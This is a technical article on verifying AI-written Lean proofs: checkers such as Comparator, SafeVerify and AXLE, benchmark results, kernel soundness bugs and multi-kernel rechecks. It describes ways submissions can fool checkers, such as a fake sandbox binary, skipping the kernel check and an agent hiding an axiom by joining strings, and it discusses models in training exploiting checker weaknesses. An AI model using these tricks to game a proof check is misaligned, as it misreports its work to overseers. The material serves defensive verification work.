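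| The submission proves a similar theorem | Comparator compares the statements |
| The submission redefines something the statement uses | Comparator compares the definitions |
| The submission declares an axiom or leaves a `sorry` | Comparator checks the axioms |
| The submission bypasses the kernel | Comparator replays the proof |

They conclude that only the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox still have to be trusted. The reference statements have to be trusted too. Fifty of the 68 came from Formal Conjectures, and an automatic pipeline translated the other 18. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the most representative statement where Formal Conjectures offered several, and reviewed all 18 translations.

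Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved Problem 1 in this run, but that attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices, so it didn't count towards the score. Astra's other 65 attempts reached the budget limit without a proof that Comparator accepted.

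The benchmark needs no expert graders because Comparator decides every case. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on written proofs of research problems, used 30 referees for 39 submissions in its second round.

The automatic verdict covers only the formal statement, however. In Problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite graphs in which removing a few edges from any finite part makes that part two-colourable. The number of edges to remove may grow with the size of the part, but only slowly. Astra's theorem shows that for some sufficiently slow rate of growth, three colours always suffice for the whole graph. The argument appears to work for a specific rate, roughly log *n* / log log *n*, but the theorem that Comparator checked doesn't include that stronger result.

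### Lean-eval and its bridge file

Lean's own benchmark, lean-eval, started in April 2026. A problem counts as solved exactly when Comparator accepts the solution. The code doesn't have to be readable or reusable, according to Lean's leaderboard page.

According to Lean's documentation of the benchmark, solvers write in `Submission.lean` and in a folder of helper files, while `Solution.lean` is the fixed bridge to the checker. For the problem `two_plus_two`, a bridge of this kind would look roughly like this:

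```lean
import Submission

theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := Submission.two_plus_two
```

The bridge repeats the reference's statement and uses the solver's theorem as its proof. The solver's theorem can be in any file, and its statement can be written slightly differently from the reference's, as long as Lean accepts the theorem as a proof of the bridge's statement. For example, it may use a definition that unfolds to the right expression. Comparator by itself would reject such a theorem because the tree for the theorem's statement differs from the reference's.

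The comparison is still necessary with the bridge. Lean reads `Submission.lean` first, so a false instance of addition there would change what `2 + 2 = 4` means in the bridge. Comparator would then reject the bridge's theorem because it contains the wrong instance. Comparator can also reject an honest solver's submission if it adds a global instance or notation that affects the statement.

Trusting a pass also doesn't require trusting the bridge, because Comparator treats `Solution.lean` as hostile. Solvers aren't supposed to edit the bridge, but the benchmark's check of changed files allows them to when they submit through a pull request. The files that need protection are the reference, the configuration and the lakefile. When solvers use the submission website, they send only a problem's identifier, and the server looks up the current version of the statement in its own catalogue.

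Solvers can check their work locally with `lake test`, which calls `lake comparator` and requires two kernels to accept the proof. The test program first removes the project's folders from the program search path. Lake normally adds a project's own program folder to that path, and Comparator searches it for `bwrap`, the bubblewrap sandbox program. A submission that placed its own `bwrap` earlier in the path might make Comparator run hostile code in a fake sandbox. For the same reason, the documentation tells users to install bubblewrap and Lean in folders that a submission can't write to.

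## Choosing a checker: speed, wrongful rejections and disagreements

Comparator's extra protection takes time, and a check strict enough to stop cheating also rejects some correct proofs. These drawbacks matter little for a single important theorem, because someone can wait for the result and look into a rejection, but they do matter to a lab that checks thousands of proofs at every step of training.

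### The AXLE study

In June 2026, Xin and colleagues compared three checkers on the same submissions. They had built one of the three, `verify_proof`, as part of the AXLE cloud service, which their company, Axiom Math, opened to the public in March 2026 (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026, *Releasing AXLE*). Like SafeVerify and Comparator, `verify_proof` compares a submission with a reference and permits only the three standard axioms.

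The researchers drew 1,000 requests at random from `verify_proof` traffic and ran each through all three tools. They ran each tool on the same type of machine, with four requests at a time and a limit of 600 seconds per request. In the table, "both" means the named checker and `verify_proof`.

| Checker | Median time | Requests per second | Both accept | Both reject | Only `verify_proof` accepts | No verdict |
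|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | – | – | – | 0 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | 51 | 941 | 7 | 1 |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | 58 | 880 | 0 | 62 |

Measured by median time, `verify_proof` is about 10 times as fast as SafeVerify and 99 times as fast as Comparator. For a large batch, it is only roughly 4 and 16 times as fast, because a few slow files take up much of the time. At the measured rates, 1,000 requests take about 39 minutes with `verify_proof`, 2.6 hours with SafeVerify and 10.7 hours with Comparator.

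Much of the difference in speed comes from loading Mathlib and rechecking declarations. `verify_proof` keeps Mathlib in memory, while the other two reload it for every request and then replay declarations through the kernel. In a separate test of compilation alone on 5,000 proofs, the median time was 1.05 seconds with AXLE and 5.14 seconds when Lean started afresh each time. SafeVerify needs two compiled files, so loading Mathlib may account for much of its 10 seconds. A stricter tool could also avoid this loading time.

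Xin and colleagues report 100% agreement between `verify_proof` and Comparator and 99.3% between `verify_proof` and SafeVerify, excluding requests without a verdict. These percentages mostly reflect agreement on rejections, because `verify_proof` rejected about 94% of the submissions and the other two tools also rejected these whenever they reached a verdict. But SafeVerify rejected 7 (12%) of the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` and Comparator both accepted. A sample of 58 is also too small to rule out rare false acceptances. If one in twenty accepted proofs were bad, the sample would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

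Comparator's 62 timeouts lost at most one acceptable proof, because the counts imply that `verify_proof` rejected at least 61 of those submissions. The counts also mean that the median times mostly describe rejected submissions, and the study doesn't give separate times for accepted ones.

All seven disagreements with SafeVerify had the same cause, which this small reference file can illustrate:

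```lean
private theorem double (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega

theorem odd_form (n : Nat) : n + n + 1 = 2 * n + 1 := sorry
```

Lean includes the file name in the stored name of a private declaration, so the helper `double` becomes `_private.Target.0.double` in the compiled reference and `_private.Submission.0.double` in the compiled submission. SafeVerify looks for every declaration in the reference, doesn't find `_private.Target.0.double` in the submission and rejects it. Comparator checks only what the statement of `odd_form` depends on, so it never looks for `double`.

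Xin and colleagues print a different kind of example, in which the private helper appears in the theorem's statement. Comparator should reject that one too, since the two statements would contain different names. The simplest precaution is to keep private declarations out of reference files.

### What `verify_proof` does not defend against

Xin and colleagues state that AXLE "intentionally does not defend against certain rare classes of adversarial inputs". To save time, `verify_proof` assumes that every declaration reached the environment through Lean's normal route, which includes a kernel check. If a submission uses a metaprogram to add a declaration called `false`, of type `False`, with the kernel check turned off, `verify_proof` accepts it but a replay rejects it.

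Axiom Math's *verify_proof* documentation page says the company doesn't expect to fix this, because other tools cover adversarial uses. It advises anyone with untrusted code to consider also running one of those tools. The researchers found no ordinary request that passed `verify_proof` but failed a stricter checker, and they describe their users as cooperative.

They also list reinforcement learning among the tool's main uses, and a model in training may not behave like a cooperative user. The paper gives an example from FormalQualBench, a benchmark by the company Math Inc., in which a coding agent declared an axiom by joining the strings "ax" and "iom", so the word never appeared in the source. `verify_proof` catches this because it lists the axioms. But an agent that finds the string trick could plausibly also find the option that skips the kernel, so `verify_proof` seems too weak to be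 the only check on a training reward.

### OEIS Open

*OEIS Open*, the August 2026 benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, gives a second comparison, between SafeVerify and Comparator. Tom Adamczewski of the research institute Epoch AI built the benchmark from 492 of the 500 conjectures that a Google DeepMind team had already formalized. The team had used a language model to choose the 500 from 2,649 open conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and an AI agent to translate them into Lean.

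Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $50 and 72 hours, and could use a command line, a text editor, Lean with Mathlib, and other mathematical software. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. DeepMind's more elaborate AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 conjectures at a similar cost. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 per attempt, Claude Fable 5 did best, resolving 44%. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

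The benchmark splits every attempt across three containers without network access:

1. The model works in the first, and only its Lean source leaves.
2. The second has a clean copy of Lean and compiles that source to a .olean file.
3. The third compiles the benchmark's own copy of the statement and runs SafeVerify on the two compiled files.

Code that runs during compilation therefore can't reach the program that accepts or rejects the proof. But SafeVerify still loads a .olean file that hostile code may have influenced, so Böving's objection to loading such files remains.

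As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran all of Opus 4.8's submissions through Comparator. It accepted every proof SafeVerify had accepted, except those for five conjectures whose Lean versions had what *OEIS Open* calls an unusual defect. The paper doesn't describe the defect, so it isn't clear whether SafeVerify wrongly accepted those proofs or Comparator wrongly rejected them. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. The score fell from 147 to 144 (30% to 29%), well within the statistical error of about two percentage points.

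Mistakes in the reference statements may well affect the score more than the choice of checker. When Adamczewski presented the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) to the encyclopedia's mailing list, Antti Karttunen replied that one claimed disproof was certainly wrong because the formal statement had confused two sequences. Another disproof used the value 0 to refute a conjecture about positive integers. Adamczewski recommended scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5. That covers a large share of the results, since the paper's list of the 100 most expensive solutions, out of 153 by the two leading Claude models, goes down to $3.

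### Why checkers reject correct proofs

A submission can repeat the reference's text exactly and still produce a different tree. Eric Wieser gave an example in a thread about Pantograph, a program that lets other software interact with Lean, started by its developer, Aniva (2025), in *Track checking function in Pantograph*. With new names, the submission looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def negative : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := {(x, y) | x * y < 0}

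theorem none_negative :
    {(x, y) : ℕ × ℕ | x * y < 0} = ∅ := by simp
```

The reference has the same theorem but not the definition of `negative`. To handle the pattern `(x, y)`, Lean creates an auxiliary function that takes a pair apart, and names it after the declaration being compiled. In the reference, the theorem uses `none_negative._match_1`. In the submission, Lean reuses an identical function it has already created for `negative`, so the theorem uses `negative._match_1` instead. Adding `negative` therefore changes the theorem's tree, even though the proof never mentions it.

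Pantograph rejected this submission, and Böving said SafeVerify and his own tool would reject it too. He thought the two statements were at best provably equal, but Wieser thought enough unfolding would make them agree. Aniva then got Pantograph to accept the submission by unfolding every definition that wasn't in both files, which suggests Wieser was right about this example.

Böving advised against having a trustworthy checker unfold these auxiliary definitions. Lean already has a function that does this, but it relies on records that the kernel never verifies, so a hostile submission might be able to forge them. His workaround was to put the statement in a separate file, as a definition that nobody edits. The reference and the submission then both import that definition, including its auxiliary function.

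Instances can cause the same problem. Addition on the integers, for example, can come directly from an instance for integers or indirectly from their ring structure, and a submission with different imports may make Lean use the indirect source. The kernel can confirm by unfolding that the operation is the same, but the expression trees differ, so a syntactic comparison fails. Joseph Myers raised this possibility in Rute's thread on the new verifier.

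The header `open Classical` is worse, because unfolding may not help. It makes available an instance that uses the axiom `Classical.choice` to decide any proposition. Suppose a statement contains `if p then 1 else 0`, and Lean uses this instance where it previously used an ordinary algorithm for `p`. The two versions are provably equal, but the kernel can't reduce one to the other because the classical instance doesn't compute. Thomas Zhu wrote in Rute's thread on who uses Comparator that his team inspected Seed-Prover's rejections of this kind by hand and found no cheating.

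### Syntactic or definitional equality

Both tests are sound if the reference and the submission use the same trusted definitions. When the kernel confirms that two statements are definitionally equal, a proof of one is also a proof of the other. The choice therefore depends mostly on speed, predictability and how many wrongly rejected proofs are acceptable.

Definitional equality accepts the proof that reached addition through another instance, and it can accept Wieser's example. But unfolding takes time, and the checker must not unfold open definitions, since their values are meant to differ. Syntactic equality is simpler to implement and explain. Myers pointed out that it also suits problems where the answer must have an exact form, because definitional equality would accept `2 + 3` in place of `5`.

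AXLE can compare statements syntactically or by definitional equality, which is now the default. Axiom Math describes the syntactic option as faster but says it can, very rarely, reject valid proofs. The June study used the syntactic option to match the other two tools, so its times and agreement rates for AXLE don't apply to the current default.

For a final verdict, syntactic comparison combined with a bridge file like lean-eval's seems best, because the solver's statement then only has to be definitionally equal to the reference. Wieser believes that Lean reuses auxiliary functions only within a file, so a bridge containing nothing else should avoid that problem too. For an `open Classical` mismatch, someone has to add a short proof that the two versions agree. Nobody can do that by hand during training, so definitional equality is more attractive there.

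### Comparing the text

Some benchmarks compare source code instead of explicit terms. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, describe this approach for a set of algebra problems. Their program deletes comments, replaces the imports with `import Mathlib`, and uses text patterns to find the headers, definitions, instances, lemmas and theorems. It then makes three checks:

- The file must not contain keywords such as `axiom`, `opaque` or `unsafe`.
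- Every definition, instance and lemma from the original problem must appear exactly, and in the same order.
- The main theorem must match the original word for word.

Files that pass go to Lean, which must report no error and no `sorry` within 300 seconds.

This check catches models that rewrite the theorem, which Jiang and colleagues observed even when the prompt forbade it. It is fast and needs no second compiled file. But models may add their own code, so the rules don't forbid additional instances. A file with the false addition `instance` from Rute's example would therefore seem to pass, because the theorem's text is unchanged. Hiding an axiom as the FormalQualBench agent did would also get past the keyword search. The check also wrongly rejects a theorem if a bound variable has been renamed, because the text differs even though Lean treats the two statements as the same.

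The choice of checker can also affect the score. When Patel ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 of the harder problems, from the part called FATE-H, 19 solutions (38%) compiled and 15 (30%) passed SafeVerify. Some of the four rejected solutions might well have passed the text check, since `native_decide` caused most of Patel's rejections and isn't among the keywords that Jiang and colleagues name.

Text matching is a reasonable first filter, particularly if the program inserts the model's proof into its own copy of the statement. It shouldn't be the last check, because it ignores how Lean interprets the text.

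### The dispute over a fast mode

In October 2025, before Comparator's release, several people in Rute's thread on the new verifier asked Böving for an official checker fast enough for training. Jannis Limperg, later one of AXLE's developers, explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a lab waits to learn which proofs to reward. He wanted an option to trust the compiled Mathlib files, and perhaps to keep them loaded.

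Böving had timed his tool on an AI proof of an Erdős problem from that day. The check took 20 seconds on one processor core, including a recheck of Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard had feared it would take an hour. Böving considered 20 seconds fine for a final judge but guessed that training would need checks of a second or less. Rute added that only submissions that compile need the full check, so the average time per submission would be lower.

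Böving also described a way to save time, which others called the axiom trick. Suppose a submission uses Mathlib's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The tool exports only that theorem's statement, as an axiom, and adds it to the permitted list, which avoids exporting and rechecking its proof. The kernel then checks the submission's own proofs. The tool must still export definitions in full, because the kernel may need to unfold them. The trick is safe only if the theorem comes from the judge's own copy of Mathlib. If the submission could alter the copy used, a false theorem could become a permitted axiom.

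Böving still refused to add a fast mode. He argued that saying a proof passed the official checker should have one meaning, so that nobody has to ask which mode was used. He also wanted to keep the tool simple. Limperg replied that the documentation could explain the options and the default could remain as strict as possible. Without an official fast mode, Limperg argued, the same complexity would end up in an unofficial tool that duplicated much of the work. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, so that a flaw in it wouldn't damage trust in the full one.

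Rute agreed that the official tool should be the final arbiter but argued that labs also needed a fast one. Without a fast tool, labs would train models to exploit weaknesses in the parts of Lean outside the kernel, and might not notice that they were doing so.

Böving was right about the name and the single meaning, as an option in AXLE's `verify_proof` shows. It lets users permit unfinished lemmas, and Axiom Math warns that errors and forbidden axioms inside those lemmas then go unnoticed. It can also permit axioms whose names match a pattern, and an adversary could name an axiom to match. The option is useful to someone developing a proof, but readers learn little from a report that a proof "passed" unless it also gives the option's setting.

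Limperg and Rute were right that people would need a fast tool, and AXLE is now one, under its own name. But it checks less than the axiom trick would, since it doesn't recheck even the submission's own declarations. Replaying those against a preloaded, read-only Mathlib would fix this. It should add little time for most proofs, because the kernel has usually already checked the same declarations during compilation.

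### Combining checks

A lab can run `verify_proof` on every attempt and Comparator only on those that pass. At the average speeds in the AXLE study, this would take about an hour and a quarter for the 1,000 requests, instead of more than ten hours with Comparator alone, although accepted proofs may be slower than average. The results would have been the same as Comparator's wherever Comparator reached a verdict. If this is still too slow for training, the lab can recheck a random sample of the rewarded proofs, which would reveal a common exploit but could miss a rare one.

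With any combination of checkers, the judge should record timeouts and crashes separately from rejections, since the two proofs that SafeVerify dropped in *OEIS Open* were acceptable.

| Use | Suitable check | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts by a person or a cooperative agent | A fast check with Mathlib preloaded, such as `verify_proof` | Run a stricter check on the finished proof |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | A fast check on every attempt, then Comparator or a replay on those that pass | Read a sample of rewarded proofs for new tricks |
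| Benchmark scores | Comparator on every solution that counts | Inspect rejections of proofs that compile without `sorry` |
| Benchmarks on machines where Comparator's sandbox doesn't work | SafeVerify, with separate containers for compiling and judging | Keep private declarations out of the reference |
| Published proofs by older provers | The SafeVerify branch or Comparator version for that Lean release | Don't port the proofs first |
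| Prizes and bounties | Comparator on a fresh machine | Accept only source files from the solver |
| A claimed proof of a famous conjecture | Comparator, with additional kernels | Have experts review the reference |

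## Rechecking accepted proofs with several kernels

Comparator ends by sending the submitted proof through Lean's kernel, so a kernel bug can undo everything that came before. Suppose a bug lets a solver construct `bad`, a proof of `False`. Anything follows from a falsehood, so the solver can then prove any reference statement in one line:

```lean
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ k, ∃ p, k < p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) := bad.elim
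```

The theorem has the right name and type, `IsPrime` has the right definition, and the axiom list contains nothing unusual. Comparator correctly reports a match, but the match is no evidence that the proof is valid.

Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few bugs of this kind until 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them.

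### Two bugs in one week

Lean 4.32.1 (22 July 2026) and Lean 4.32.2 (28 July 2026) each fixed a bug that let a malicious metaprogram get a proof of `False` past the kernel. Only the bug fixed in 4.32.2 affected Comparator.

Patrick Hulin found the earlier bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean uses temporary variables while building a term, and a finished declaration must not contain any. The kernel checked for them in theorems and ordinary definitions but not in opaque definitions, whose bodies it never unfolds. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attack works only if the malicious code runs in the same process as the kernel, and such code already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator's kernel runs in a process that never executes the submission's code, so the bug did not affect it.

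The bug fixed in 4.32.2 concerned nested inductive types, which contain themselves inside another type. A tree whose nodes hold lists of smaller trees is an example:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The kernel handles such a type by generating an auxiliary type that stands for the list of trees. Some types have phantom parameters, which they accept but never use in their data. The auxiliary type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked what the submission had put in them. Lean's elaborator does check them, so an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug, but a metaprogram can send a declaration straight to the kernel.

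Exporting the proof doesn't help here because the defect is part of the declaration. The export preserves it, and Comparator's kernel skips the same check. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore warns that an attacker could exploit the bug even against Comparator.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes how a false result exposed the bug. The Collatz conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture with no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour.

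An independent kernel should have caught this. The main one, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the phantom parameters. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted Kumar's repository because of an unrelated bug. That version didn't verify the name of a structure's type when a term extracted a field from the structure, so it wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel ignored.

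Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was a week old when Gopinathan reported the bug in the official Lean kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. A third kernel, Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from there.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two bugs in two programs, but that users need current versions of both. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming instead. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker can also write compiled files directly or alter memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms wherever they come from. This also applies when Comparator is used, because it accepts an export of the submission from anyone.

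### Further fixes in August and September

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used AI to search the kernel for more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes and marks two of the bugs as affecting Comparator users: the phantom parameters and a mistake about universe levels. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more bugs.

| Release | Flaw | Comparator affected? | Effect on nanoda |
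|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Temporary variables could remain in opaque definitions | No | Not stated |
| 4.32.2 | The kernel never checked phantom parameters in nested types | Yes | Current version rejects the bad proof |
| 4.33.0 | The kernel could miss that a universe level might turn out to be `Prop` | Yes | Rejects the bad proof |
| 4.34.0 | Whether two terms counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Probably | Rejects the bad proofs |
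| 4.34.0 | If the kernel couldn't tell whether a type was a proposition, it assumed that it wasn't | Probably | Accepted the bad proof |
| 4.34.0 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Probably | Unaffected |

The notes for 4.34.0 don't mention Comparator, so the earlier claim is qualified with "probably". According to the notes, the three bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources. Because nanoda reads only exports, any bad proof tried on it had already been exported successfully. Triggering the overflow required at least 18 GB of free memory.

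The mistake about propositions weakens the argument in de Moura's postmortem, because it let a single bad proof past both the official kernel and nanoda without a second, unrelated bug. Independent authors can easily make the same mistake because they have little to work from besides the official kernel, and an author who matches its behaviour can also reproduce its errors. When Breitner announced the *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), a public test site for Lean kernels, he remarked that there was not much else to serve as a specification.

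Lean's editor can also show blue ticks for an invalid proof even when the kernel has no bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that the editor marks as correct under Lean 4.33.1. The flaw was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, and the security company found it while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean 4.34.0 fixed it.

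Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and considers the apparent cases publicity stunts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is more pessimistic and announces a bet that within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and occupy experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw could be a misstated theorem or a kernel bug. The Collatz episode makes such a proof technically plausible, but it is weak evidence that a model would produce one unprompted. The DeepSeek case is better evidence of that, though it didn't involve the kernel. Running another kernel often takes only minutes of computing time, so the precaution seems worthwhile even if Breitner is right.

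### Sending one export to several kernels

Exports make extra checks convenient because a checker written in any programming language can parse and check them without running the submission's code. The `lake check` command exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel, inside a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option adds nanoda, Lean4Lean and two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron. It also adds a second build of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program when memory becomes corrupted instead of letting it return a wrong answer. This build is meant to catch the kind of flaw that the overflowing counter caused.

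In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena compared 36 kernels on 97 invalid and 150 valid exports. These are the results for the ones that come with Lean:

| Kernel | Language | Invalid proofs | Valid proofs | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official (4.35.0) | C++ | 97 rejected | 150 accepted | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 rejected | 148 accepted, 2 declined | 16.0 min |
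| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 rejected | 143 accepted, 7 wrongly rejected | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined | 9.55 min |

A kernel declines a proof that uses a feature the kernel doesn't support, and the Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declining. None of the five kernels accepted an invalid proof. The suite includes the July exploit, and developers fix their kernels when a test fails, so these scores are good evidence that the known bugs are gone, but weaker evidence that there are no unknown ones.

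Acceptance by all five kernels is weaker evidence than five independent checks would be, because some of the kernels share a design or a runtime. Lean4Lean follows the official kernel closely, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Lean4Lean, con-leche and the official kernel also all run on Lean's runtime. Someone who can run only two kernels should choose two that differ in both design and runtime, such as the official kernel and con-ron.

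### What is proved about con-leche and con-ron

Adding kernels makes a shared bug less likely but doesn't rule it out. Breitner thought the real fix was a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro had been working on such a proof for Lean4Lean for years. In August 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types, the area of the July bug. De Moura thinks finishing this part would have exposed the bug.

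Breitner first tried a shortcut. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step of every check in set theory. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. One part was kept as a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which builds complicated inductive types out of a few basic ones and proves that they behave as they should. It also catches the two exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for the equality bug in the 4.34.0 list.

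Con-leche has one proof that covers the whole checking algorithm, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and each term to an element of its type's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so no accepted environment can contain a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". It also addresses the concern that Lean's logic might be inconsistent.

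De Moura is clear that con-leche isn't bulletproof. Several things remain to be trusted:

- The set theory used for the model has to be consistent.
- The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. The Arena's tests include a large export named con-leche. If this is the kernel's own development, as the name suggests, then nanoda and many other kernels have accepted it too.
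- Someone has to read the theorem that Claude proved and confirm that it expresses consistency, as with any other reference statement.
- A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could make the compiled program behave differently from the verified code.

Con-ron is meant to reduce this last risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron still depends on the Rust compiler and on Aeneas, but a bug in either is unlikely to match one in Lean's compiler or runtime. De Moura therefore recommends running both.

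### Commands that compare and commands that only recheck

`lake check --paranoid` does not use a reference file, although its name might suggest that it is the strictest test available. If a project defined every number to be prime and then proved the twin prime conjecture, all the kernels would accept the proof because it is valid for that definition. Breitner deliberately limited the Arena in the same way. When Rute suggested adding tests with a reference file, Breitner preferred to keep the two problems separate.

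| Command | Compares with a reference? | Kernels |
|---|---|---|
| `lake check` | No | Official |
| `lake check --paranoid` | No | All five, plus the hardened official build |
| nanoda, con-leche or con-ron on an export | No | The one being run |
| `con-leche --compare` | Yes | con-leche |
| `lake comparator` | Yes | Official, plus any listed in its configuration |

For an untrusted submission, the judge should start with `lake comparator` and list additional kernels in its configuration. `lake check --paranoid` is useful to authors who already know what their own theorems state.

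`con-leche --compare` takes exports of the reference and the submission, and reimplements Comparator's matching of statements. This protects against a bug in Comparator's matching code, which extra kernels would not reveal. De Moura describes the consistency proof as covering which environments con-leche accepts, so the matching is best treated as a second, unverified implementation.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

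On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages but chose not to publish it, and had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Mathematicians therefore had to rely on the Lean check.

The statement was the easy part to check. The main theorem is `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`, which uses Mathlib's own definition. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, excluding the zeros at the negative even integers and the point 1, where the function has a pole. There are four other theorems, including the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

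The community wrote a reference file that imports only Mathlib and contains these five statements, each ending in `sorry`. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, exported it and computed the exported file's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. The hash matched the one from an automatic build in someone else's repository, so the two exports were identical and neither machine had altered the reference.

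Sutherland then checked the proof itself, using Claude Code to run the programs. All 175,187 modules compiled under Lean 4.33.1 without errors. The five theorems use only the three standard axioms, and the submission declares no axioms of its own. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from Mathlib's dependencies were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

Here are the checks of the proof and their results by 22:05 UTC that day:

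| Check | Input | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `leanchecker` | Compiled files, one module at a time | All 175,187 accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted, 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| `con-leche --compare` | Both exports | All five theorems match | Under 4 min on 64 threads |
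| Lean4Lean | Compiled files, one module at a time | All 175,187 accepted, 5 after a rerun | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Official kernel, normal and hardened | Full export | Still running | – |
| `lake comparator` | Both exports | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running | – |

Someone who recorded only "pass" or "fail" could easily have reported two of the results as flaws in the proof. Five modules contain long computations that exceeded Lean4Lean's default step limit, and they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types, but a newer con-leche built from source did support it.

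The checks on the full export mattered more than the replay by `leanchecker`. `leanchecker` has to match the Lean release that wrote the compiled files, so it presumably used the kernel from Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bugs fixed in 4.34.0. Con-leche's proof rules out such programming mistakes, and Sutherland built Con-leche with Lean 4.36.0.

### The unfinished runs

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced full confidence in the proof, with the Lean FRO's endorsement. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export. The announcement goes through the four questions Buzzard had set out on Xena nine days earlier: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

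The announcement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the runs Sutherland had listed as unfinished still had no result the next morning: the normal and hardened official kernels on the full export, and the kernel stage of Comparator. The announcement may have counted the replay by `leanchecker`, which uses the official kernel but reads compiled files rather than the export. Maier's is the last detailed account of those runs, so their final result remains undocumented.

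This doesn't put the proof in doubt. Two kernels of different design, nanoda and con-leche, had accepted the complete export, and con-ron had too by the time of Maier's account. Two separate tools had matched the statements. A second build, in a sandbox without network access, produced an identical export, which answers the worry that code in the submission had tampered with the first build. Others had also combined the proof with existing work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. That result passed a complete Comparator run, though Maier doesn't say which kernels the run used.

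The unfinished runs mainly show that rechecking is slow. The export is 61.6 GB of text, and the official kernel checks it on a single thread. De Moura knows of a Lean project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries with over a billion, and he says the current approach to external kernels won't scale that far. The Lean FRO is working on a binary export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

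### What to publish with a verdict

Sutherland's page is a good model for reporting a check, because a reader can see exactly what ran and repeat it. A published verdict should record at least the following:

| Record | In the Riemann check |
|---|---|
| The reference file, its imports and the hash of its export | Five statements importing only Mathlib; hash begins `bd484ac9` |
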